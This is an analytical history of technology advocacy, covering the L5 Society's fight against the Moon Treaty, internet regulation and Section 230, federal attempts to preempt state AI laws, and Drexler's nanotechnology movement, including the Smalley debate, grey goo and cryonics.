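The society had no lobbyists in Washington. Henson had read about Ratiner, who was then fighting the seabed-mining rules, and Carolyn Henson, the society's president, telephoned him in August. He told her that about $100,000 would be enough to defeat the treaty. The board argued over whether to fight it. Jerry Pournelle, a science fiction writer, reportedly thought the cause was lost, and an international lawyer on the board supported the treaty, but the majority voted to oppose it and hired Ratiner. According to *Bulletin from the Moon Treaty Front* (1980), an L5 News advertisement, the fight had cost close to $50,000 by the end of November, and the society had raised about a third of that. The largest donation was $600.

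Ratiner briefed young volunteers, who went from office to office in Congress explaining the treaty's faults. Among them was Eric Drexler, later known for his work on nanotechnology. Ratiner also gave the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a draft letter to the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, and its senior Republican, Jacob Javits, then wrote to Vance opposing the treaty. Michaud dates their letter to November 1979, but Multinational Monitor's *Corporations Battle Moon Treaty* (1980) gives 30 October. Representative John Breaux of Louisiana sent a similar letter.

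The State Department suspended action on signing. American diplomats had supported the treaty at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 5 December. But several US agencies then began a joint review, which was repeatedly delayed. In February 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space* gave 1 May as the expected date for a report. Henson (1980), in *Moon Treaty Update*, gave the deadline as 30 May. In July Owen told the Senate that he expected no decision until the following year. By 1981 the country had a new president, and the reviewers never submitted their report.

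### Did the Senate defeat the treaty?

The Senate never voted on the Moon Treaty, although many accounts, including Mayer's, say that the L5 Society and others successfully opposed ratification there. A president has to sign a treaty and send it to the Senate before the Senate can vote on it, and neither Jimmy Carter nor Ronald Reagan did so. The July 1980 hearings probably caused some of the confusion. A subcommittee on science and space held them to gather information, and its parent committee had no jurisdiction over treaties.

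*UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (L5 News, 1982), the society's reprint of a 1981 magazine report, said that officials considered the treaty a "dead issue" under Reagan, although neither he nor the Senate had taken an official position. The treaty came into force in 1984 for the few countries that had ratified it. In 2024 it had seventeen member countries, which did not include any of the three that launch their own astronauts.

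The society therefore helped to stop a signature, which is a smaller achievement than defeating a treaty in the Senate.

### How much difference did the society make?

*Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), the L5 Society's report on the Senate hearings in *L5 News*, said that anyone in Washington would give L5 members "all the credit" for the delay. Michaud disagrees. Thomas Heppenheimer, one of O'Neill's followers, told Michaud that L5 had been "the tail on a very large dog". Michaud concludes that members of Congress, and Ratiner himself, opposed the treaty mainly because of the seabed. Accepting "common heritage" on the Moon would have made it harder for the United States to resist the same principle in the oceans, where companies were ready to invest.

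The Moon Treaty's corporate opponents included Kennecott Copper, a mining company that Ratiner had represented over the Law of the Sea, and United Technologies, an aerospace conglomerate that bought newspaper advertisements accusing the treaty of "socializing the moon". Carolyn Henson reported that the treaty also had critics within the State Department, who had started the joint review after arguing in a memorandum that the United States had nothing to gain from signing.

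But the society did pay Ratiner to work on this treaty at a time when his other clients cared more about the oceans. He also told Michaud that having the society as a client made him more credible, because he could say he represented citizens with principles and not just companies with money at stake.

The formula for counterfactual influence can separate the signature from the final result. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that without the L5 Society, Carter had a 0.35 chance of signing before he left office in January 1981, and that the campaign cut this to 0.05. The chance of no signature was then 0.95 with the society and 0.65 without it, so its influence on that outcome was:

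**0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30**

To join the treaty, the United States also needed the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. Suppose the chance of getting it after a signature was only 0.1, with or without the society, because of the seabed. The chance of joining was then 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035 without the society and 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 with it. Its influence on whether the country stayed out was:

**0.995 − 0.965 = 0.03**

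On these numbers, the campaign had ten times as much influence on the signature as on American membership. Even 0.30 may be too high. If mining companies would have sent Ratiner to fight the Moon Treaty anyway, Carter's chance of signing without the society might have been 0.10, and the society's influence on the signature would fall to 0.05. Historians might be able to settle this from the companies' files, but not from public campaign literature.

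A UN official told Multinational Monitor that the Soviet Union would sign the Moon Treaty as soon as the United States did, and that twenty or thirty more countries would follow. If the official was right, the society may have done more to weaken the treaty abroad than to keep the United States out of it. But this was one official's prediction, and the Soviet Union had resisted the "common heritage" principle for years.

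Later American policy suggests that the society's long-run influence was small. In 2020 the White House's *Encouraging International Support for the Recovery and Use of Space Resources* ordered diplomats to object if anyone treated the Moon Treaty as binding custom. The Space Review described that order as strengthening a position the United States had held for decades, and governments of both parties kept to that position long after the L5 Society merged into another group in 1987. Nobody has yet built a colony or a commercial mine on the Moon, so the campaign has changed the rules for a technology but has not brought it closer.

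### Solar power satellites and missile defence

In January 1980 the Carter administration's budget left out $5.5 million for further studies of solar power satellites. One writer in the society's newsletter had said the satellites would spur space colonisation more than any other project in prospect. Mark Hopkins, an economist on the board, organised a phone tree of 500 to 700 volunteers. Each telephoned other people, who were all supposed to call or write to Washington. Ratiner and Drexler visited congressional staff again.

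Congress approves spending in two steps. One set of committees authorises a programme, and another provides the money. The campaigners won in both authorising committees, but a House appropriations subcommittee then refused the money, and the studies ended.

The same society, with the same lobbyist and some of the same volunteers, had won a few months earlier, but this time it was asking for something, and a proposal can fail at any stage. If a proposal has to pass four committees or votes, with an independent 0.7 chance at each, it succeeds with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, and its opponents win 76 per cent of the time. The satellites also had less powerful supporters. Some aerospace engineers and a union leader helped, but no industry had as much at stake as the miners had in the seabed. Michaud adds that people organise more readily against a threat than for something as distant as living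 in space.

He also shows that the society's claims of victory could be unreliable. In 1977 the society campaigned to save a space probe to Jupiter, and its leaders believed they had played an important supporting role, but congressional staff and administration officials generally told him that its influence had been marginal at best.

After 1980 the society talked less about colonies and more about space stations and business. It grew to about 9,500 members in 1984 by Michaud's count, nearly twice the peak McCray gives. Some leading members turned to missile defence. Keith Henson argued that orbiting defences against nuclear missiles might speed up the settlement of space, and his former wife, Carolyn, supported them too. In 1981 Pournelle helped form an advisory council that included many L5 members and urged the Reagan administration to build such defences. Reagan announced a programme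 in 1983, but generals and weapons scientists had also been recommending one to him.

Daniel Graham, a retired general, called his missile-defence campaign High Frontier, the title of O'Neill's book, and recruited members of L5. This came close to co-opting the movement, though many of the recruits joined willingly. Other members objected to weapons in space, and the issue divided the society. The movement had begun with plans for peaceful new communities, but it supplied volunteers for an arms programme, mainly because only the Pentagon had money for large structures in orbit.

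### Barlow's declaration and the Communications Decency Act

On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that included the Communications Decency Act. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send "indecent" material to someone under eighteen or to display "patently offensive" material online where a minor could see it. The same day John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, wrote "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "You have no sovereignty where we gather," he told the governments of the industrial world. He claimed that governments had neither the right to rule the internet nor any effective means of doing so. Within months, thousands of websites had copied the text.

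Campaigners defeated the act in court. The American Civil Liberties Union sued as soon as Clinton signed it, and Barlow's Electronic Frontier Foundation was one of its fellow plaintiffs. Libraries, publishers and online companies, including America Online and Microsoft, brought a second case. Three judges in Philadelphia blocked the act's main provisions in June 1996, and the Supreme Court upheld their ruling a year later in *Reno v. ACLU*.

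The Court reasoned that adults have a constitutional right to indecent speech, though not to obscenity. Most websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age, so to avoid prosecution they would have had to remove material that adults were entitled to read. Parents could instead protect children with filtering software. Two of the nine justices would have kept part of the ban, but none voted to uphold all of it.

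Barlow had denied that governments had any authority online, but his allies won by asking a US court to enforce the Constitution. The precedents were also older than the movement. In 1989, a year before the foundation existed, the Court had struck down a ban on indecent telephone recordings for much the same reason. A case against the Communications Decency Act would probably have succeeded without anybody who shared Barlow's philosophy. The campaigners and companies contributed evidence about how the web worked, which helped persuade the Philadelphia judges that it deserved more protection than broadcasting.

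Barlow's claim about enforcement held for less than five years. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo, an American company, to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo disputed the court's authority but soon banned such items from its auctions.

### Section 230

The Supreme Court left Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in place. Under that section, an online service does not legally count as the publisher of what somebody else posts there.

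Two earlier cases led Congress to write Section 230. In 1991 a federal judge compared the online service CompuServe to a bookshop and ruled that it was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter because it had not read the material on its system. In 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, because Prodigy removed offensive posts from its message boards, much as a newspaper editor would. Together, the rulings meant that a company that moderated its service risked more liability than one that did not.

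Suppose a small website publishes restaurant reviews, and a customer writes that one restaurant's kitchen has rats. If this is false, the owner can sue the customer. Under the Prodigy ruling, the owner could also sue the website if it had ever deleted a rude review. The website could not inspect every kitchen, so it would have to delete any complaint that might bring a lawsuit, or else stop moderating. Under Section 230, the website can delete what it likes and keep the rest, and the owner can sue only the reviewer. This protection does not cover federal crimes or copyright, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking.

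Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed Section 230 in 1995 as an alternative to criminal penalties for indecency, and the House approved it by 420 votes to 4. Online companies and civil liberties groups supported it. The campaigners won, but the rule also protected businesses and appealed to members of Congress who wanted companies to remove more pornography.

### The 1997 framework for electronic commerce

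In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Ira Magaziner, a presidential adviser, led the work after long consultation with business. Its first principle was that "the private sector should lead". Other principles were that governments should avoid undue restrictions and keep any necessary rules simple and minimal. Congress followed in 1998 with a temporary ban on new taxes on internet access.

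The framework's language somewhat resembled Barlow's, but he had wanted governments out of the internet altogether. Clinton's officials wanted enforceable contracts, copyright protection and a worldwide market for American companies. They were also still trying to restrict exports of strong encryption, which Barlow's followers opposed.

### Movement, industry or constitution?

The movement and the industry usually wanted the same thing, which makes it hard to tell whose influence mattered. The best evidence comes from a law on which they disagreed, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The act banned breaking the digital locks on films, music and software, in many cases even for a lawful purpose. Digital-rights groups, academics and librarians objected, but film studios and record companies wanted the ban, and Congress passed it. The act also protected online companies from copyright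 claims over their users' uploads, provided they removed the material after a complaint.

Timing also weakens the case that the movement shaped the early internet through law. In 1980, ten years before the Electronic Frontier Foundation began, the Federal Communications Commission chose not to regulate data services the way it regulated telephone companies. That decision let early internet providers grow with little regulation.

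In 2000 the European Union, where Barlow's movement was much weaker, protected websites from liability for their users' posts if they quickly removed material once they learned it was illegal. This rough comparison suggests that the United States would probably have adopted some kind of protection without him, though perhaps a narrower one. Light regulation was due mostly to companies, and free speech protections mostly to the Constitution. The campaigners had the most influence on details, such as the evidence in *Reno*, and on the language politicians used to describe the policy.

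### The Californian Ideology

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media theorists in London, examined that language in their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology". They argued that writers and entrepreneurs around San Francisco had combined the hippies' belief in freedom with the New Right's belief in free markets. Technology made the combination plausible by offering a future in which everyone would be both "hip and rich". Both left-wing and right-wing readers could oppose regulation, because the left could see the internet as a community outside the state and the right could see it as a market.

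Barbrook and Cameron thought this ideology rested on a false history. The American military had paid for the network that became the internet, and defence contracts had supported much of California's electronics industry. They also thought the ideology ignored people too poor to take part in the digital future, many of them black. They wanted Europe to combine public investment, private business and community projects, and offered France's Minitel as an example. The French state had given millions of households free terminals for looking up telephone numbers, booking trains and chatting.

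Louis Rossetto, the editor of *Wired*, replied angrily that Europe had fallen behind because of high taxes and state direction. Later events seemed to support him. American companies came to dominate the web in Europe over the next decade, and France shut down Minitel in 2012. But he did not answer the historical point that the US government had funded the internet's early development.

Another objection is that the essay describes *Wired* better than it describes the wider movement. The cypherpunks' mailing list included socialists, and Richard Stallman's free software movement attacked companies, not the state. In the early 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked regulators to ensure that telephone companies offered affordable digital lines to the public.

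The essay's account of influence is suggestive but hard to test, because the 1997 framework fits two explanations. Utopian language may have helped politicians of both parties present light regulation as liberation, or they may have already chosen light regulation for commercial reasons and adopted the language afterwards.

### What light regulation allowed

Section 230 made it much cheaper to start a website on which strangers could publish. A small company could accept millions of videos or reviews without paying lawyers to check them, and Wikipedia's volunteers could write about living people without exposing the charity that runs the site to lawsuits over what they wrote. Some of these sites would have existed under the European rule, but they would have removed more material after complaints.

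The same policy did little to stop a few companies from becoming very large. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and American regulators allowed both purchases. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google, which handled about nine in ten US searches, had illegally protected its monopoly. In his declaration, Barlow had attacked governments and the old media industries but hardly considered that online companies might come to govern the places where people gathered.

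Light regulation was only one cause of this concentration. People join the network their friends already use, and a search engine improves as more people search with it. Europe had stricter privacy rules than the United States, yet the same American companies dominated there. Repealing Section 230 might even help them, because Google can afford thousands of moderators and lawyers and the restaurant-review site cannot. Stricter review of mergers and a privacy law would have been more direct remedies, and neither would have required Congress to repeal Section 230.

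### Overriding state AI laws

Section 230 also overrides any state law that conflicts with it, an effect lawyers call *preemption*. The federal government has tried since 2025 to override state AI laws in a similar way, but Congress has not yet passed a statute that does so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes most of the attempts since December 2025.

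| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill | The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans sought another bill to carry similar language | Congress passed no override |
| December 2025 | An executive order created a task force to sue states over AI laws, and cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones | The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, which the state rewrote before any court ruled |
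| March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's | Still a proposal when the commission asked for comments |
| June to November 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bipartisan bill, later the FRONTIER Act | Not law, and under revision |

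Those who want light regulation of AI face a harder task than the L5 Society, which could win if the president did nothing. States can pass AI laws unless Congress acts, so supporters of an override have to get a bill through both chambers. They kept trying after the 99–1 vote, as Quinlan reported that November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but they still had to find a bill that could pass.

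An executive order avoids Congress but has less legal force than a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the Federal Trade Commission can abolish a state law on its own authority. The threat of federal action may still lead states to weaken their laws. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The federal lawsuit may have encouraged this, but so may opposition from local businesses, which had already led Colorado to postpone the original law in 2025.

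The attempts also differ in whether they would write a rule or only block one. The 2025 ban would have stopped states from enforcing their laws without putting a federal standard in their place. Section 230 went further by settling who was responsible for a post. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Section 230. It would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, while leaving general law and protections for children in force. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an early draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

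As with the internet, it is hard to separate believers from investors. Marc Andreessen, who wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, runs a venture capital firm that has campaigned for a federal override and owns shares in many AI companies that would benefit from one.

The politics may now move the other way. Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to remain varied but thinks a federal standard could follow. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones standing. Somebody would then have to decide which laws are more protective, which could be hard if, for example, a state required fewer audits than Congress but published all the results.

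## Influence through research funding: nanotechnology and cryonics

Congress also shapes technology by paying for research. In 1980 it refused the L5 Society $5.5 million for studies of solar power satellites. Eric Drexler, one of the society's young lobbyists, later shifted his attention from space to molecules and popularised the word "nanotechnology". By 2023 the US government had spent about $40 billion on research under that name, but the scientists and officials who set up the programme wanted little to do with Drexler or the machines he had proposed.

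Cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them, attracted some of the same enthusiasts as nanotechnology. Its supporters also quarrelled with established scientists, and no large research programme developed around it.

### From proteins to assemblers

As an undergraduate at MIT, Drexler worked as Gerard O'Neill's research assistant. In the late 1970s he became interested in protein engineering and in a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman about building tiny machines. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into particular shapes, and living cells use them to cut, join and move other molecules. In *Molecular Engineering* (1981), Drexler proposed designing new proteins as simple machinery that would hold reactive molecules in position so that they bonded where the engineer wanted. As McCray explains, these devices would then build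 "second-generation machines", which could eventually make materials and devices with every atom in its planned place.

Drexler argued that a tool could still reach the right spot even though atoms vibrate constantly, because the vibrations are small compared with the distances between atoms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his argument.

Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986) for general readers. Its central idea was the assembler, a device that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together with atomic precision. A later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), opens with coal and diamonds, which are the same atoms arranged differently. Drexler concluded that people who controlled how atoms were arranged could make almost anything. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that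 he expected assemblers to manufacture without pollution, give people near-immortality and open the solar system to settlement.

A single assembler would be useless on its own. Suppose that it adds a million carbon atoms a second to a diamond. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so the work would take:

**5 × 10²² ÷ 10⁶ = 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 1.6 billion years**

Drexler therefore wanted assemblers to begin by copying themselves. In a passage that appears in Singularity Weblog's *Our Grey Goo Future*, he imagined starting with one replicator and doubling the number every thousand seconds as each one built a copy of itself. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, and together they could make the gram of diamond in eight and a half days. Ten more doublings, in under three hours, would cut that to about twelve minutes.

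*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, described the physics in detail and put the machinery in a desktop-sized factory. Tiny fixed devices would join molecules into small parts, conveyors would carry the parts to larger devices, and computers would control the process. Drexler argued that shrinking a moving part a million times lets it work a million times as fast, so the factory would produce a great deal for its weight. It could also build another factory, which kept the advantage of self-replication without machines that roamed freely.

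### The Foresight Institute

Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, moved to Silicon Valley in 1985 and founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto the next year. Both had been active in the L5 Society, but they wanted an organisation that focused on ideas and relied less on mass campaigning.

Much of their support came from the software industry. John Walker, whose company Autodesk sold design software, reasoned that designing atomically precise structures would require a molecular version of that software. Mitch Kapor, a founder of Lotus Development and of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, was another early donor. A more typical donor was a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his employer went public and gave a few thousand. Peterson told McCray that such people loved the idea that "they could do with atoms what you can do with bits". The Association of American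 Publishers named *Nanosystems* the best computer science book of 1992, rather than honoring it in chemistry or engineering.

By 1993 the institute was offering substantial prizes, named after Feynman, for work towards building atomically precise products with molecular machines. University and corporate researchers won them, and for several years the prizes kept the institute in touch with mainstream science. Because they rewarded work that others had already funded, they probably did more for reputations than for research budgets. At one conference, a reporter for MIT Technology Review found enthusiasts and serious researchers "floating past each other", largely unaware of each other's ideas.

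### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

The government's programme grew mainly out of its own officials' work. Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, traces its ideas to a programme on nanoparticles that he proposed to the National Science Foundation in 1991. Staff from several agencies began meeting in November 1996 to discuss their plans, according to the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002). Roco took their proposal to the White House in March 1999. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 at the California Institute of Technology, where Feynman had taught.

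Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $270 million in 2000 to $464 million in 2001 and about $605 million in 2002. Officials told the council that 25 to 30 per cent of the 2002 increase came from agencies reclassifying or reallocating research money they already had.

Relabelling was easy because the official definition was broad. It covered the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), where "unique phenomena enable novel applications". Computer chips, catalysts and the particles in sunscreen could all qualify, and the definition did not require machinery that places molecules. Jacobstein (2006) remarks in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that by size alone most of chemistry would count.

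In 2003 Congress made the programme permanent through the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 3 December. *Nano-Bio-Genesis* (2007) gives the planned funding as $3.7 billion over four years.

One version of the bill would have ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for building with assemblers, was technically sound. If it was, the study would also have produced a timeline and a research agenda. The final version required only a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves. Chemists had already achieved that. According to The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented nanotechnology companies, admitted that the alliance had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The article favors Drexler, but the admission is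 good evidence because it came from his opponents. The alliance's president had mocked the idea of a plot as a fantasy of "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits" and people living in their mothers' basements.

The initiative's leaders didn't object to grand promises. According to McCray, Roco wrote that nanotechnology and other fields might together bring a "golden age" and "an epochal turning point in human history". The programme kept much of the movement's hopeful language but left out its founder and his machines, which is a fairly clear case of co-optation. Drexler later complained that others had hijacked the word "nanotechnology" to get funding for materials research. He had no exclusive claim to the word, since a Japanese researcher had used it before him.

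### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Two days before Bush signed the act, *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley. Smalley had won a Nobel Prize for helping to discover a new form of carbon, and he was a leading campaigner for federal nanotechnology funding.

In 2001 Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that molecular assemblers were impossible. To place one atom, he wrote, a machine would also have to control the atoms around it, which would take several fingers. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too big to fit into the space. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that the atom would stick to the finger that carried it.

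Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours without anything holding them. Enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells) and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins) already did precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes but wrote that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, silicon or anything else that needs other conditions. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that works without water, Smalley wrote, he should explain it, because chemists had been missing it for centuries.

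Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and collide at random. In his factories, machinery would bring each pair of molecules together at the right place and angle and keep them away from everything else they might react with. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or choose a different product.

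Smalley wrote in his last letter that pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but seldom the one you want. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and guiding them along it requires something very much like an enzyme. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler was right that Smalley's argument about fingers did not apply to his proposal, and Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* cites research from 1984 in which enzymes worked in organic solvents without water. But neither man could settle how many reactions Drexler's machines could perform. Drexler's allies had calculations, including one in which a tool carries a carbon atom to a diamond surface, twists through 90 degrees to break one bond and pulls away to break the last, leaving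 the atom behind. Nobody had built that tool, and even if the reaction works, a factory would need many more.

### The National Research Council's assessment

The 2003 act asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study self-assembly. The council's committee decided to consider complex molecular manufacturing as well, so the lobbyists' change to the act's wording did not entirely prevent an assessment of it.

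The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices but not for very complex ones, because it has no way to correct errors. If one part in 10,000 is misplaced, a device with 100 parts would come out perfect about 99 per cent of the time, but one with 100,000 parts would do so only about once in 22,000 attempts. Complex products therefore need machinery that checks and sorts the parts.

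The committee was cautious about Drexler's machinery. His arguments used accepted science, but few experiments had tested the main ideas, and the tools for building the first machines did not exist. The committee compared his work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published a study of space rockets in 1903, decades before anyone could build one. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurately his proposed factories would run, or which research would lead to them. It recommended funding experiments that could link the theory to practice.

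Drexler has since called these recommendations favourable. They were more favourable than Smalley's verdict, since the committee did not find assemblers impossible. But it did not endorse Drexler's performance figures, and it wrote that his arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. The comparison with Tsiolkovsky is also more flattering to Drexler than it appears, because people remember the visionary engineers whose machines eventually worked.

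### Grey goo

Smalley ended his last letter: "You and people around you have scared our children." He meant the fear of grey goo, that self-replicating machines might escape and turn the living world into copies of themselves. Drexler had raised it in *Engines of Creation*. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* quotes his warning that artificial bacteria could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The danger comes from assemblers repeatedly doubling their numbers, which is also what would make them useful.

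Gray goo took up only two paragraphs and a footnote of Drexler's book, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, but magazines spread the idea. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that people should give up developing such dangerous technologies. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama joined him in asking for a moratorium. Drexler instead thought the United States and its allies had to do the research first, because somebody else might misuse the technology. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of tiny machines, appeared in 2002.

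The Foresight Institute held a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to write nanotechnology safety guidelines. The published guidelines, which were revised after the workshop, state that replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Designers could make them depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They could also encrypt a machine's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it, which would prevent harmful mutations from spreading. The group wanted researchers and companies to regulate themselves and did not endorse a treaty, because it thought countries that ignored a ban would gain an advantage. By 2006, Jacobstein's revision said that manufacturing did not need free-living replicators, and it covered the possible toxicity of ordinary nanoparticles.

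The 1999 nanotechnology guidelines were modeled on the rules that biologists adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Biologists were already splicing genes when they wrote those rules, but nobody could build a replicator in 1999, so the guidelines had no experiments to make safer. They may still have improved the movement's own designs.

Smalley's evidence that grey goo had frightened the public came from a talk he gave to about 700 school students near Houston. Hundreds of them had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he read the best thirty. Almost half of the writers assumed that nanobots could copy themselves, and most were frightened of what they might do. These were prize essays by students preparing for a lecture on nanotechnology, so they cannot represent the public. They also don't show whether Drexler's book or Crichton's novel influenced the students, or what the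 students would have thought without either. To test whether grey goo changed opinion, researchers would have to describe nanotechnology to two similar groups, mention grey goo to only one, and compare their views.

Federal spending on nanotechnology more than doubled in the two years after Joy's article, despite fears of grey goo, and the Senate passed the 2003 act by unanimous consent. Those fears may still have affected which research was funded, since they gave the programme's supporters a strong reason to call assemblers impossible.

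### Cryonics and boundary work

Luke Muehlhauser compared nanotechnology with cryonics in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He wanted to know how donors had helped young research fields grow, and these two had grown unusually slowly.

The Cryonics Society of California froze its first patient, the retired psychology professor James Bedford, in January 1967. Its members injected him with an anticoagulant and put him in a capsule of liquid nitrogen. By 2017 cryonics organisations had preserved only about 250 people. For years they could not explain how anyone would revive their patients, until Drexler suggested that molecular machines might repair frozen cells. Cryonics newsletters took up the idea eagerly, and the physicist Gerald Feinberg and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, both prominent supporters of cryonics, served on the Foresight Institute's board.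 The association with cryonics did not help Drexler with academic scientists, and in 1991 a Stanford engineering professor said of him, "He's too far out."

Muehlhauser found that both movements sought publicity before they had done much technical work. This irritated scientists in the nearest established fields, who were chemists for nanotechnology and cryobiologists (who study the effects of cold on living things) for cryonics. Some wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in large sums of money. Both movements also disparaged these scientists, whose help they needed. The Foresight Institute wrote that an "old guard" of chemists felt "confused and threatened" by molecular manufacturing. In a letter addressed to the president, Drexler advised that policymakers "need not defer to the judgment of narrow technical experts".

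The scientists responded with what sociologists call *boundary work*, in which an established scientific community defines who counts as a scientist and what counts as science, and keeps others out. Cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed their professional societies' bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining, and urged California's funeral regulator to investigate them. They threatened to boycott the only company that made suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. Muehlhauser took these details from a history by a cryonicist and warns that it may be biased.

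He calls his explanation a rough impression and is very uncertain whether publicity, disparagement or boundary work made much difference to either field. Their slow growth might be due entirely to doubts about whether revival and assemblers are possible.

### Would better manners have helped?

Those doubts probably explain most of it. Scientists build careers on experiments they can finish, and committees award grants for such experiments. A young cryobiologist could not hope to revive a frozen person within a normal career, and the tools a young chemist needed to build an assembler did not exist. More tactful movements would have faced the same obstacle.

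The order of events also makes bad manners a less likely cause of Drexler's exclusion. The Foresight Institute's remarks about the old guard come from a reply to Smalley written after December 2003, when the initiative was nearly four years old. They may have prolonged the quarrel, but they came too late to have caused the exclusion. Publicity is a more likely cause, because it began in the 1980s and had made Drexler controversial among scientists by the early 1990s.

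However, infeasibility does not easily explain everything the opponents did. If the NanoBusiness Alliance was sure that assemblers were impossible, it had little to fear from a study, which would have settled the matter in its favour. It had more reason to worry that a study would keep Drexler's ideas, including grey goo, in the news. Cryobiologists also did not need to threaten a manufacturer of storage vessels to refute a claim about frozen cells, and they seem to have been protecting their field's reputation. Boundary work may therefore have denied both movements a fair hearing, even if one would not have brought them much money.

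### How much of the money was due to Drexler?

The New Atlantis gives Drexler nearly all the credit for federal funding of nanotechnology, arguing that politicians thought they were funding his version of it. Representative Michael Burgess did speak in November 2003 of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication", but by then the federal initiative was well established and easy to support.

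McCray is more cautious and thinks that thousands of researchers would be doing similar work today without Drexler, though perhaps under another name or in a more scattered way. The history of the instruments supports this view. Physicists at IBM in Zurich had designed a microscope that could image individual atoms, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* appeared. In 1990 IBM researchers in California used such a microscope to spell out the company's name in xenon atoms. Worry about foreign competition also gave officials another reason to fund the research.

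The best evidence for Drexler's influence comes from Smalley. He wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology", and he later helped persuade the government to fund the field. As Drexler's opponent, he had no reason to invent this, although he may have been softening his criticism with a compliment. Drexler probably had some influence on how soon the money came and how much research was grouped under one name, but most of that research would have been funded anyway.

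His influence on funding for assemblers themselves was close to zero. Hardly anyone outside his circle was proposing assemblers, so a government programme to build them would have been very unlikely even without the movement. Even if his fame led officials to avoid anything that resembled his proposals, the movement could not have lowered the chance of such a programme much.

### Protein design arrives by another route

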